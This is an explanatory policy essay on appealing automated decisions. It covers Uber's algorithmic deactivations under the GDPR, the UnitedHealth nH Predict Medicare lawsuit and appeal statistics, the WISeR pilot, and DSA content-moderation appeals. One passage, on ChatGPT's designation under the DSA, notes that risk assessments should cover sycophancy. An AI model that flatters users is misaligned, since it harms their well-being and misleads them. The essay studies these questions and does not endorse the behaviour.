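To meet this standard, Uber could tell a driver that its software blocked her account because eight of her last 50 trips were at least 30% longer than the recommended route, and that five such trips would not have triggered a block. She could then show that roadworks had closed the usual road during four of those trips. If Uber accused her only of "fraudulent activity", she would have no specific claim to answer.

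Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Uber argued in Amsterdam that fraudsters could use the information to evade detection, which is a real risk if Uber discloses exact thresholds. The Court of Appeal allowed Uber to withhold some details but required it to disclose the main factors and their general weight. In *Dun & Bradstreet* the Court of Justice added that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

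### Eight years from the first deactivations to the fine

A driver whom the software blocked in 2018 waited eight years for the authority to rule that such deactivations were unlawful. Throughout that time, the deactivations fitted the definition of a lawful but harmful deployment, because no regulator had enforced the existing law against them. Uber had already dropped the policies before it was fined, so the fine can't have ended them, but the complaint, the investigation or the lawsuits may have helped to end them.

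Some of the delay came from the way the EU handles cross-border cases. The French regulator received the complaint, the Dutch one investigated, and regulators elsewhere had a say in the draft decision. The same complaint led to two earlier fines, €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

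The drivers who sued got a ruling sooner but had trouble enforcing it. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied with the April judgment and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The judge said Uber might be withholding information deliberately to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model", as quoted in Personnel Today.

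The 2026 fine is large enough to get other companies' attention. PPC Land calculates that it is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, or slightly less than one week's revenue. The legal maximum is 4%. None of the fine goes to the drivers, who have to claim compensation separately. PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action.

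Another collective claim would extend Article 22 beyond deactivations. A Dutch foundation argues in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber also breaks the rule when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The estimate is preliminary and comes from one side in a lawsuit.

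If the claim succeeds, human review will be an awkward remedy because, although a person can examine a deactivation, nobody can check the price of every ride before the app offers it. Drivers would probably gain more from a clear explanation of how the software sets pay and a way to challenge the formula as a group.

### Where the rule is moving

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would replace that right with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The most important change is to the contract exception. At present, a company that could have used a human reviewer will struggle to show that full automation was "necessary". Under the proposal, the fact that a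 human could make the decision would not prevent the company from relying on software alone.

PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have been different under that text. Uber could have argued that suspending suspected fraudsters was necessary for its contracts with drivers, and its current use of human reviewers would not have defeated that argument. It would still have had to let drivers contest the decisions. The finding that Uber told drivers too little rests on a different article.

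The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the British version of Article 22 and generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase means.

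The British approach reflects more accurately how many decisions software already makes, and it avoids paying people to approve results they barely read. But it relies on the affected person to request a review, as Colorado's law will, so a wrongful suspension stands if the driver never asks. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

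Regulators are trying to define meaningful review more precisely. The Dutch authority's draft guidance, which it put out for consultation in March 2025, would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to exercise that authority when necessary. The EDPB has chosen recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. Hiring would be a useful test of what counts as human involvement in a decision. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, software alone has arguably rejected the other 950.

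## Insurance denials in Medicare and the appeals against them

Drivers in Amsterdam had to go to court to find out how much Uber's reviewers had contributed to its decisions. In a similar dispute, patients in the United States are suing the insurer UnitedHealth Group over whether doctors or a prediction tool called nH Predict decided to stop paying for their care. Medicare patients can also appeal a denial, and researchers can use federal data to estimate what share of denials are reversed on appeal.

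### Medicare Advantage and prior authorization

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for treatment directly. More than half of the people in Medicare are instead in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the benefits under contract. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains, within limits, when members use less care.

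Under prior authorization, an insurer must agree that a treatment is medically necessary before it will pay. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need this approval for some services, usually expensive ones. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024, compared with about 625,000 reviews in traditional Medicare, according to the health policy research organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). An insurer can also review a stay that has already begun and stop paying for the rest of it. The nH Predict lawsuit is largely about these "continued stay" reviews.

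### What nH Predict does

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then told him that a longer stay was "not medically necessary". According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he had received only two and a half weeks of physical therapy. His family appealed, lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later.

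UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of about six million earlier patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility for care and rehabilitation after a hospitalization, and how much help the patient will need afterwards.

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth let these estimates override the judgement of patients' own doctors. They allege that it told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, an employee could let one patient stay longer than predicted, but would then have to send others home sooner.

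UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors and apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, but they still use it to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review a continuing stay.

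Those review dates could affect the outcome even if every medical director ignored the prediction. Suppose two patients each need 25 days of care, and each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a stay. The patient with the shorter predicted stay has reviews on days 14 and 21, and the other has one only on day 21. The first patient's chance of a wrongful denial is 19%, and the second's is 10%. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, which may reduce this effect.

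A doctor's involvement also proves little if it is brief. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a separate lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, whose doctors allegedly denied claims in batches at about one a second. For naviHealth, it would help to know how often medical directors approve the cases that coordinators send them. That rate alone can't show whether the directors checked the evidence, so it would also help to read a sample of the files.

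### What the court will decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He described the remaining question as whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions (quoted in US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The court will not rule on whether Lokken needed more therapy, so UnitedHealth could win or lose regardless of whether most of its denials were medically right.

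Patients normally have to complete Medicare's five-stage appeals process before they can sue. Judge Tunheim waived that requirement because he found that the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The plaintiffs say that reaching the last stage often takes years. They also allege, and UnitedHealth denies, that the company gives up the few cases that reach a judge, so that nobody completes the process and gains the right to sue.

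On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins settled a dispute over what evidence UnitedHealth must disclose. She ordered it to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also has to disclose:

- its policies for nursing facility claims since 2017, two years before it began using the tool
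- the savings it expected on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) when it bought naviHealth
- how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on that care
- its internal AI review board's oversight of nH Predict
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for a sample of 300 patients

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs will struggle to test the tool's accuracy without them, but a contract claim about who made the decisions depends much more on the staff records.

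Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to look at the company's records. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so it's unclear from the figure how much of the increase came from nH Predict.

The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaid premiums, arguing that they paid for a review by medical staff and did not get one. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the amendment on 1 September (*Minute Entry*, 2026).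 Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. Both dates may be pushed back, because in September Elkins extended another deadline and asked the parties to propose new ones. Even on the May schedule, a trial would start more than four years after Lokken's death.

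### Why 90% is not the error rate

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure based on their claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal. The figure therefore covers only appealed denials, which the plaintiffs say are about 0.2% of all denials. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate among all the denials could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

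The 0.2% figure comes from a KFF study of a different market, the plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act. UnitedHealth objects that the 90% figure appears to describe Medicare Advantage insurers in general. That figure also fits poorly with the experiences of two plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. An outside reviewer upheld UnitedHealth's decisions against them more than once, though a few cases can't establish a rate.

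A successful appeal also does not show that nH Predict made a bad estimate. To measure the tool's accuracy, a researcher would have to compare the predicted stay with the stay each patient needed. Using the actual stay would overstate the tool's accuracy, because when a patient goes home after the insurer stops paying, a short prediction looks correct even if the patient needed more time.

### How many denials appeals reverse

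According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. The figures do not show which denials involved AI. They also exclude most of the decisions at issue in the Lokken case, because when an insurer stops covering a stay already under way, the patient appeals to an outside organisation, not to the insurer.

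To find the correction rate, we multiply the appeal rate by the overturn rate:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3%

Of 4.1 million denials, about 471,500 led to an appeal, and 380,500 of those appeals succeeded. More than 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them.

The inspector general of the US health department studied requests for three kinds of post-acute care, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the results. The last column is the product of the two before it.

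| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Patients who appealed denials of skilled nursing care almost always won, yet 83% of all skilled nursing denials still stood. Appeals succeeded more than twice as often for skilled nursing as for either of the other two types of facility, but the share of all denials that were overturned was only about four percentage points higher.

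KFF suggests two explanations for the 95%. Insurers may be routinely refusing nursing care that patients need, or they may give way on appeal because a denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there would lower the plan's official quality rating. In the second case, some of the reversed denials may have been defensible. Even so, an insurer that reverses almost every denial that is appealed should reconsider its reasons for refusing.

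### Errors that nobody appeals

People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. Doctors are more likely to spend time on an appeal that looks easy to win, so mistakes are probably less common among the denials that go unappealed. Illness could have the opposite effect if it leaves the patients who most need care least able to appeal.

The table applies three assumptions to the 3.6 million unappealed denials. It treats every reversed denial as an error and every upheld denial as correct.

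| How often unappealed denials were wrong | Errors left standing | Share of all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| As often as appealed ones (80.7%) | 2.93 million | 11.5% |
| Half as often (40.4%) | 1.46 million | 20.6% |
| One tenth as often (8.1%) | 0.29 million | 56.5% |

Even under the middle assumption, appeals would leave almost four errors uncorrected for each one they corrected. The range is wide because the published data contain no information on whether unappealed denials were correct.

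Independent doctors could review a random sample of 1,000 unappealed denials fairly cheaply and estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points. If they did this for each large insurer, Medicare would learn much more about the quality of the insurers' decisions than it does from the overturn rate.

### The figures for 2025

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. The 2024 figures cover all insurers and every kind of request, including the urgent ones that the 2025 appeal results leave out, so comparing the two years doesn't show that insurers became stricter or appeals less successful.

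KFF also had to average the figures differently. Insurers published percentages without the number of requests, so KFF weighted them by membership rather than by requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal numbers of members, weighting by membership would give an average denial rate of 8.5%, although together they would have denied only 6.4% of requests.

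UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Someone comparing plans by denial rate could easily think Elevance refused care to far fewer people.

Nobody can calculate a correction rate for 2025 from these figures, because insurers did not have to publish how many denials led to an appeal. A proposed federal rule would require them to publish the numbers behind their percentages. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, so researchers could study those decisions separately.

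### Why patients don't appeal

Some patients have no reason to appeal, because the refusal was right or their doctor found an alternative. Others don't know they can appeal, or are too ill to do it. KFF points out that appealing can be complicated and time-consuming for patients and their doctors.

Appealing can also be financially risky. Lokken's family paid $400 to $470 a day for the nursing facility. At those prices, a family that keeps a patient there during a ten-day appeal risks a bill of $4,000 to $4,700, and a family that takes the patient home may lose the care it is appealing for. People with savings can more easily afford that risk, so an appeals process may correct more errors for wealthier patients even if reviewers treat everyone alike.

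Patients who win an appeal may be denied coverage again. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, Glennette Kell badly injured her leg in August 2023, and her doctor recommended about three months of nursing care. UnitedHealth stopped paying after two weeks. An outside reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September, but the insurer had sent a second denial the day before and sent another on 5 October. This time the reviewer agreed with UnitedHealth, and Kell paid about $10,000 herself. The plaintiffs allege that the company immediately issues new denials to patients who win, hoping that they will give up. UnitedHealth denies this, and a patient's need for care can change within two weeks.

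After Kell had another operation that November, her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility, but she went home because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse coverage. If she never made a request, no count of denials would include her, so even a correction rate misses people whom earlier refusals have discouraged from seeking care.

### The insurers' case

Insurers can reasonably argue that someone has to check whether expensive care is necessary. Doctors and nursing facilities also have a financial interest when they earn more by treating patients for longer. In traditional Medicare, the average stay in 2023 cost $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. UnitedHealth Group says Congress created Medicare Advantage partly because private plans were better able to control costs.

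There is some evidence that prior authorization can save money safely. When traditional Medicare required it for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys, Medicare saved about $650 million over four years. The government extended the requirement nationwide in 2020 after finding that it met the conditions for expansion, which included maintaining access and quality of care. This result may not apply to nursing care, where a wrong refusal can send a patient home too soon.

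Insurers can also fairly object to treating every reversal as a mistake. If a doctor omits a test result and supplies it on appeal, the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the evidence available. KFF accepts that missing documents could explain some reversals, but its data do not show how many.

The inspector general found that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Insurers often have time to ask for a missing document before denying a request. In 2025 the large Medicare Advantage insurers answered half of standard requests within about a day, although the rules allowed them 14 days (reduced to seven in 2026). An insurer that took another day or two to get the document could sometimes spare the patient both the denial and the appeal.

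### WISeR and paying for refusals

Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in its traditional programme, where patients have rarely needed approval in advance. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some treatments for orthopaedic pain.

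Private technology companies review the requests, and a clinician must check every refusal. The government pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, but withdraws the payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds. It also audits the companies' decisions.

Critics object most to the payment formula, because a vendor earns money by refusing care. The government answers that appeals and audits will make wrongful refusals unprofitable, but that depends on how many of them are discovered.

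The older prior authorization programmes in traditional Medicare suggest that appeals alone will uncover few wrongful denials. KFF reports that in 2022, patients or providers appealed against 6.4% of denials in these programmes and won 28.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned only 1.8% of all denials, about a fifth of the 2024 rate in Medicare Advantage.

Suppose a vendor earns 10% of averted spending, so it makes $1,000 by refusing a $10,000 implant and nothing by approving it. If 6.4% of wrongly refused patients appeal, all of them win, and the government takes back the $1,000 each time, the vendor still keeps an average of $936 per wrongful refusal. To remove the incentive, the government would have to charge a further penalty of about $14,600 for each successful appeal.

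Audits could achieve the same result with a smaller penalty, because they don't depend on patients to complain. If auditors caught one wrongful refusal in five, a penalty of $4,000 on top of the lost fee would cancel the gain. The calculation doesn't include other pressures on a vendor, such as the risk of losing its contract. Some providers will also get a refusal corrected by resubmitting the request with better evidence.

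Clinicians can also protect patients from the incentive if their pay and performance reviews do not depend on how much care they refuse. They would also need enough time to read each file, since automation bias could otherwise lead them to approve the software's recommendations. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs will look for evidence of both problems in the staff records that Elkins ordered the company to produce.

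Savings don't measure whether WISeR works, because refusing an implant saves the same amount whether the refusal is right or wrong. A fair evaluation would publish the share of audited refusals that were wrong and compare patients' health with that of similar patients in states outside the pilot. It should also check a sample of approvals, since Medicare hired the vendors to prevent wasteful treatment.

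## Appeals against content moderation in the European Union

Social media users in the European Union can appeal when a platform deletes a post, suspends an account or leaves up something they have reported. Platforms make many of these decisions with software. In the first half of 2025, they made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users three chances to find out why a platform removed a post and to get it back.

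### What happens to a removed post

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes the case of a Czech photographer of artistic nudes who, in December 2025, disputed Facebook's removal of a picture. The nipples in the photo were blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta.

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the rule the post broke and the facts behind the decision, disclose whether software found the post or decided to remove it, and explain how to appeal. A photographer accused of breaking a nudity rule, for example, could then point out in an appeal that the nudity was blurred.

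Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform may use software to help decide the complaint, but it may not rely on software alone, and qualified staff must supervise. This right applies even if a person removed the post, whereas the GDPR's right to contest covers only fully automated decisions.

Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The photographer chose Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. A certified body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average.

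It overturned the removal and recommended that Facebook restore the photo for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026. Meta could have refused, because platforms must engage with outside bodies "in good faith" but are not bound by their rulings. A court's ruling would be binding, but few people would sue over one picture.

Users pay little or nothing to take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies, all free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. (*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, mentions a nominal filing fee at the Hungarian body.) Users therefore don't face the kind of financial risk that Gene Lokken's family took when they appealed.

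Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward bodies for handling more cases rather than for making good decisions. Users also choose the body, so a body may attract more cases by ruling in their favour. Medicare's WISeR pilot has the opposite incentive, because companies earn money by refusing requests. Appeals Centre Europe also has a link to Meta, since it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*.

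### How often users win

Most successful appeals are made through platforms' internal systems. Since the Act began to apply, users have appealed 165 million decisions this way, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Not all of these reversals are due to the Act, because some platforms offered appeals before it existed.

The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. The European Commission counted just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Appeals Centre Europe alone received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds that more than 19,600 of these initially appeared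 to be within the centre's scope, and that the centre's staff could inspect the content in nearly 5,000 decisions. They overturned the platform's decision in 74% of those.

The rate was 59% in the previous report, which covers the year to March 2026 and so overlaps with the new one by six months. Part of the rise comes from scams, which Appeals Centre Europe began accepting in December 2025. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026) reports that platforms had broken their own rules in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where they left up suspected scams. One case involved a deepfake of a Moldovan economist promising a 2,000% return. Without about 1,000 of these scam cases, the overall rate would still be around 71%, so scams explain only about three of the 15 percentage points. As with insurance denials, none of these percentages is an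 error rate for all decisions.

The earlier report has a fuller breakdown.

| What the user disputed | Disputes in scope | Rulings based on the content | Platform overturned in those rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left online | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% |

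### Winning by default

The 2,907 rulings based on content were only 28% of the decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made that year. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default. Including the default rulings would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but a platform's failure to cooperate doesn't show that its moderation decision was wrong.

Suspended users fare worst. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. When reviewers could examine a suspension, they agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of cases. If this small sample is typical, many users who won by default because Meta did not supply the content had broken the rules, while those who had followed the rules usually gained only a letter in their favour.

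User Rights, a Berlin body, has a similar problem. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, but in only 72.1% of those where it did a substantive legal review. When users disputed a restriction on their content and the platform was supposed to provide that content, 66% of rulings rested on missing information. These figures come from Eder and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights.

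Platforms have some legitimate reasons for not sending content. Their records may be spread across several internal systems, and some say they cannot find the post. The Austrian body said a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. In 2025 YouTube said Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement. Yet in the year to September 2026, YouTube's owner, Google, supplied two of the more than 850 items that Appeals Centre Europe requested.

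A platform also has little to gain by cooperating. If it withholds the post, it loses by default but can ignore the result, and it avoids the risk of a reasoned ruling that it misapplied its own rules. Regulators could change this by making default rulings binding until the platform produces the content. Some scammers would temporarily get their accounts back, but the platform could prevent that by sending the evidence.

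### How often platforms comply

User Rights measures compliance in two ways. The first is how often a platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should. The rate was 64.9% overall, almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. This measure includes cases in which the platform had nothing to change because User Rights agreed with it.

The second measure is how often users got what they asked for, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases where the platform corrected itself as soon as User Rights contacted it. Such corrections made up 35.8% of all completed cases, with more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. A quick correction is better for the user than a favourable ruling two months later that the platform may ignore.

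Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate how often platforms comply with its decisions because the platforms don't consistently report what they did. After sending platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, it knew of only a handful that they had carried out. The platforms had rejected the rest or not replied.

The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, concluded that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and more good-faith cooperation. It lists fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of rulings among the main problems. It did not assess whether the largest platforms were breaking the law.

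### Yearly assessments of systemic risk

An appeal has to be about a particular decision, but a platform can harm people without making a decision that anyone would dispute. For example, a teenager may lose sleep watching an endless feed of videos that are each harmless on their own. The DSA addresses this kind of harm through separate rules for platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month.

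Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their services create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. A company must consider these effects even if every post involved is legal. It must also assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as changing a feed's design. Independent auditors check compliance each year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

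These rules can stop something lawful, as they did with TikTok Lite. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain, where it rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings, objecting that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and did not have to show that any individual video was harmful. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

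Other results are less clear. The Commission's first fine under the Act, against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not systemic risk. In December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to reduce the risk of scams on Facebook and Instagram, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding. Because fraud was already illegal, the case mainly tests how well the Act enforces existing limits.

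The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 34 will therefore require OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's effects on users' mental well-being, and that assessment should cover sycophancy. Article 34 can cover small harms to many people, whereas the amended New York law covers only harm from a single large incident. But the designation doesn't give ChatGPT's users access to the outside dispute-settlement bodies, because Article 21 covers only online platforms.

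As with release thresholds at AI companies, the company writes the first assessment itself, and the Act sets no maximum level of harm. The Commission can reject the company's judgement, but it must show that the measures were inadequate.

### Why Britain dropped "legal but harmful"

The United Kingdom considered regulating lawful content more directly. The Online Safety Bill that the government introduced in March 2022 would have made the largest platforms assess the risk to adults from types of legal content that ministers listed. In July 2022 the government proposed a list that included abuse below the criminal threshold, material promoting self-harm or eating disorders, and harmful false claims about health. Platforms would have had to state in their terms whether they removed, restricted or allowed each type, and apply those terms consistently.

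The strongest objection was that the government would be suppressing speech it was unwilling to ban. When Parliament creates a criminal offence, it has to define the conduct and defend that definition in public, and anyone accused can defend themselves in court. None of these safeguards apply when a company deletes a post under its own terms. In *Free for All?* (2021), a House of Lords committee argued that if the government considers a type of content sufficiently harmful, it should make it illegal. The Bill would also have let ministers add to the list through secondary legislation, which Parliament can reject but usually can't amend. Even people who trusted the ministers of 2022 had reason to worry about who might hold that power later.

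Platforms would also have had an incentive to delete too much. Suppose users write a million posts about suicide, and 10,000 of them encourage it. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would remove 9,000 harmful posts and 29,700 others. More than three quarters of the deleted posts would be harmless, and some would be from survivors or people asking for help. A regulator could fine a company heavily for leaving up a harmful post, but the company would risk much less by deleting a survivor's. Adults would lose posts they were legally entitled to write and read.

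The duty did not require any platform to delete anything. A company could comply by announcing that it allowed all legal content. But few large companies would want to announce that they allow posts promoting suicide, especially to a regulator with the power to fine them, so the duty would still have put pressure on them to delete legal content.

In November 2022 the culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, dropped the duty, citing the risk that platforms would remove legitimate speech. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires the largest platforms to enforce their own terms and offer adults tools to filter certain content. It also keeps duties to protect children from some legal material. The charity Samaritans objected that people don't stop being vulnerable to suicide content when they turn 18, and this is a serious drawback of the change.

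Platforms can still delete lawful posts under their own terms now that the duty has been dropped, and the British regulator, Ofcom, does not decide individual disputes. A British photographer in the same position would have no equivalent of Appeals Centre Europe. People who opposed the duty on free speech grounds therefore have a good reason to support outside appeals.

The same objection applies in part to the EU's systemic risk rules, because the Commission can press a platform over lawful content too. But the Act also counts harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, which gives platforms a legal reason not to delete too much. The objection is also much weaker when a company changes a feature, as when TikTok ended TikTok Lite's rewards, because this does not remove anyone's videos.

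### Can single appeals repair a system?

Evelyn Douek, a law scholar at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators wrongly treat moderation as a series of small court cases about individual posts. The most important choices come earlier, such as how likely a violation must be before a filter deletes a post, or how many moderators work in each language. Nobody receives a statement of reasons for those choices, so nobody appeals them. Mistakes are unavoidable at this scale, and making a filter stricter catches more harmful posts but also deletes more innocent ones. Douek proposes that regulators examine how companies make these trade-offs, and that the staff who enforce the rules be separated from those responsible for growth and lobbying.

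Simple arithmetic supports her argument. Suppose a platform makes 100 million decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. An outside body that reviewed 5,000 cases and corrected 3,700 would fix less than 0.2% of the two million mistakes. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 1.9% would prevent 100,000 mistakes. Internal appeals correct far more mistakes than outside bodies do, but each correction still depends on a user noticing the mistake and complaining, and the filter will repeat the mistake unless it is changed.

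Appeals can help find faults in a platform's filter. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for remedies that correct "both outcomes and rules". Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use trends in rulings by outside bodies to adjust their automated systems and retrain moderators. Because the DSA lets people dispute both removals and decisions to leave posts online, the rulings can also show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

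Appeals Centre Europe's reviewers overturned 65 of 100 removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, but none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, they overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. These figures suggest that platforms are too strict about restricted goods and services and too lenient about hate speech, although 19 cases is a very small sample.

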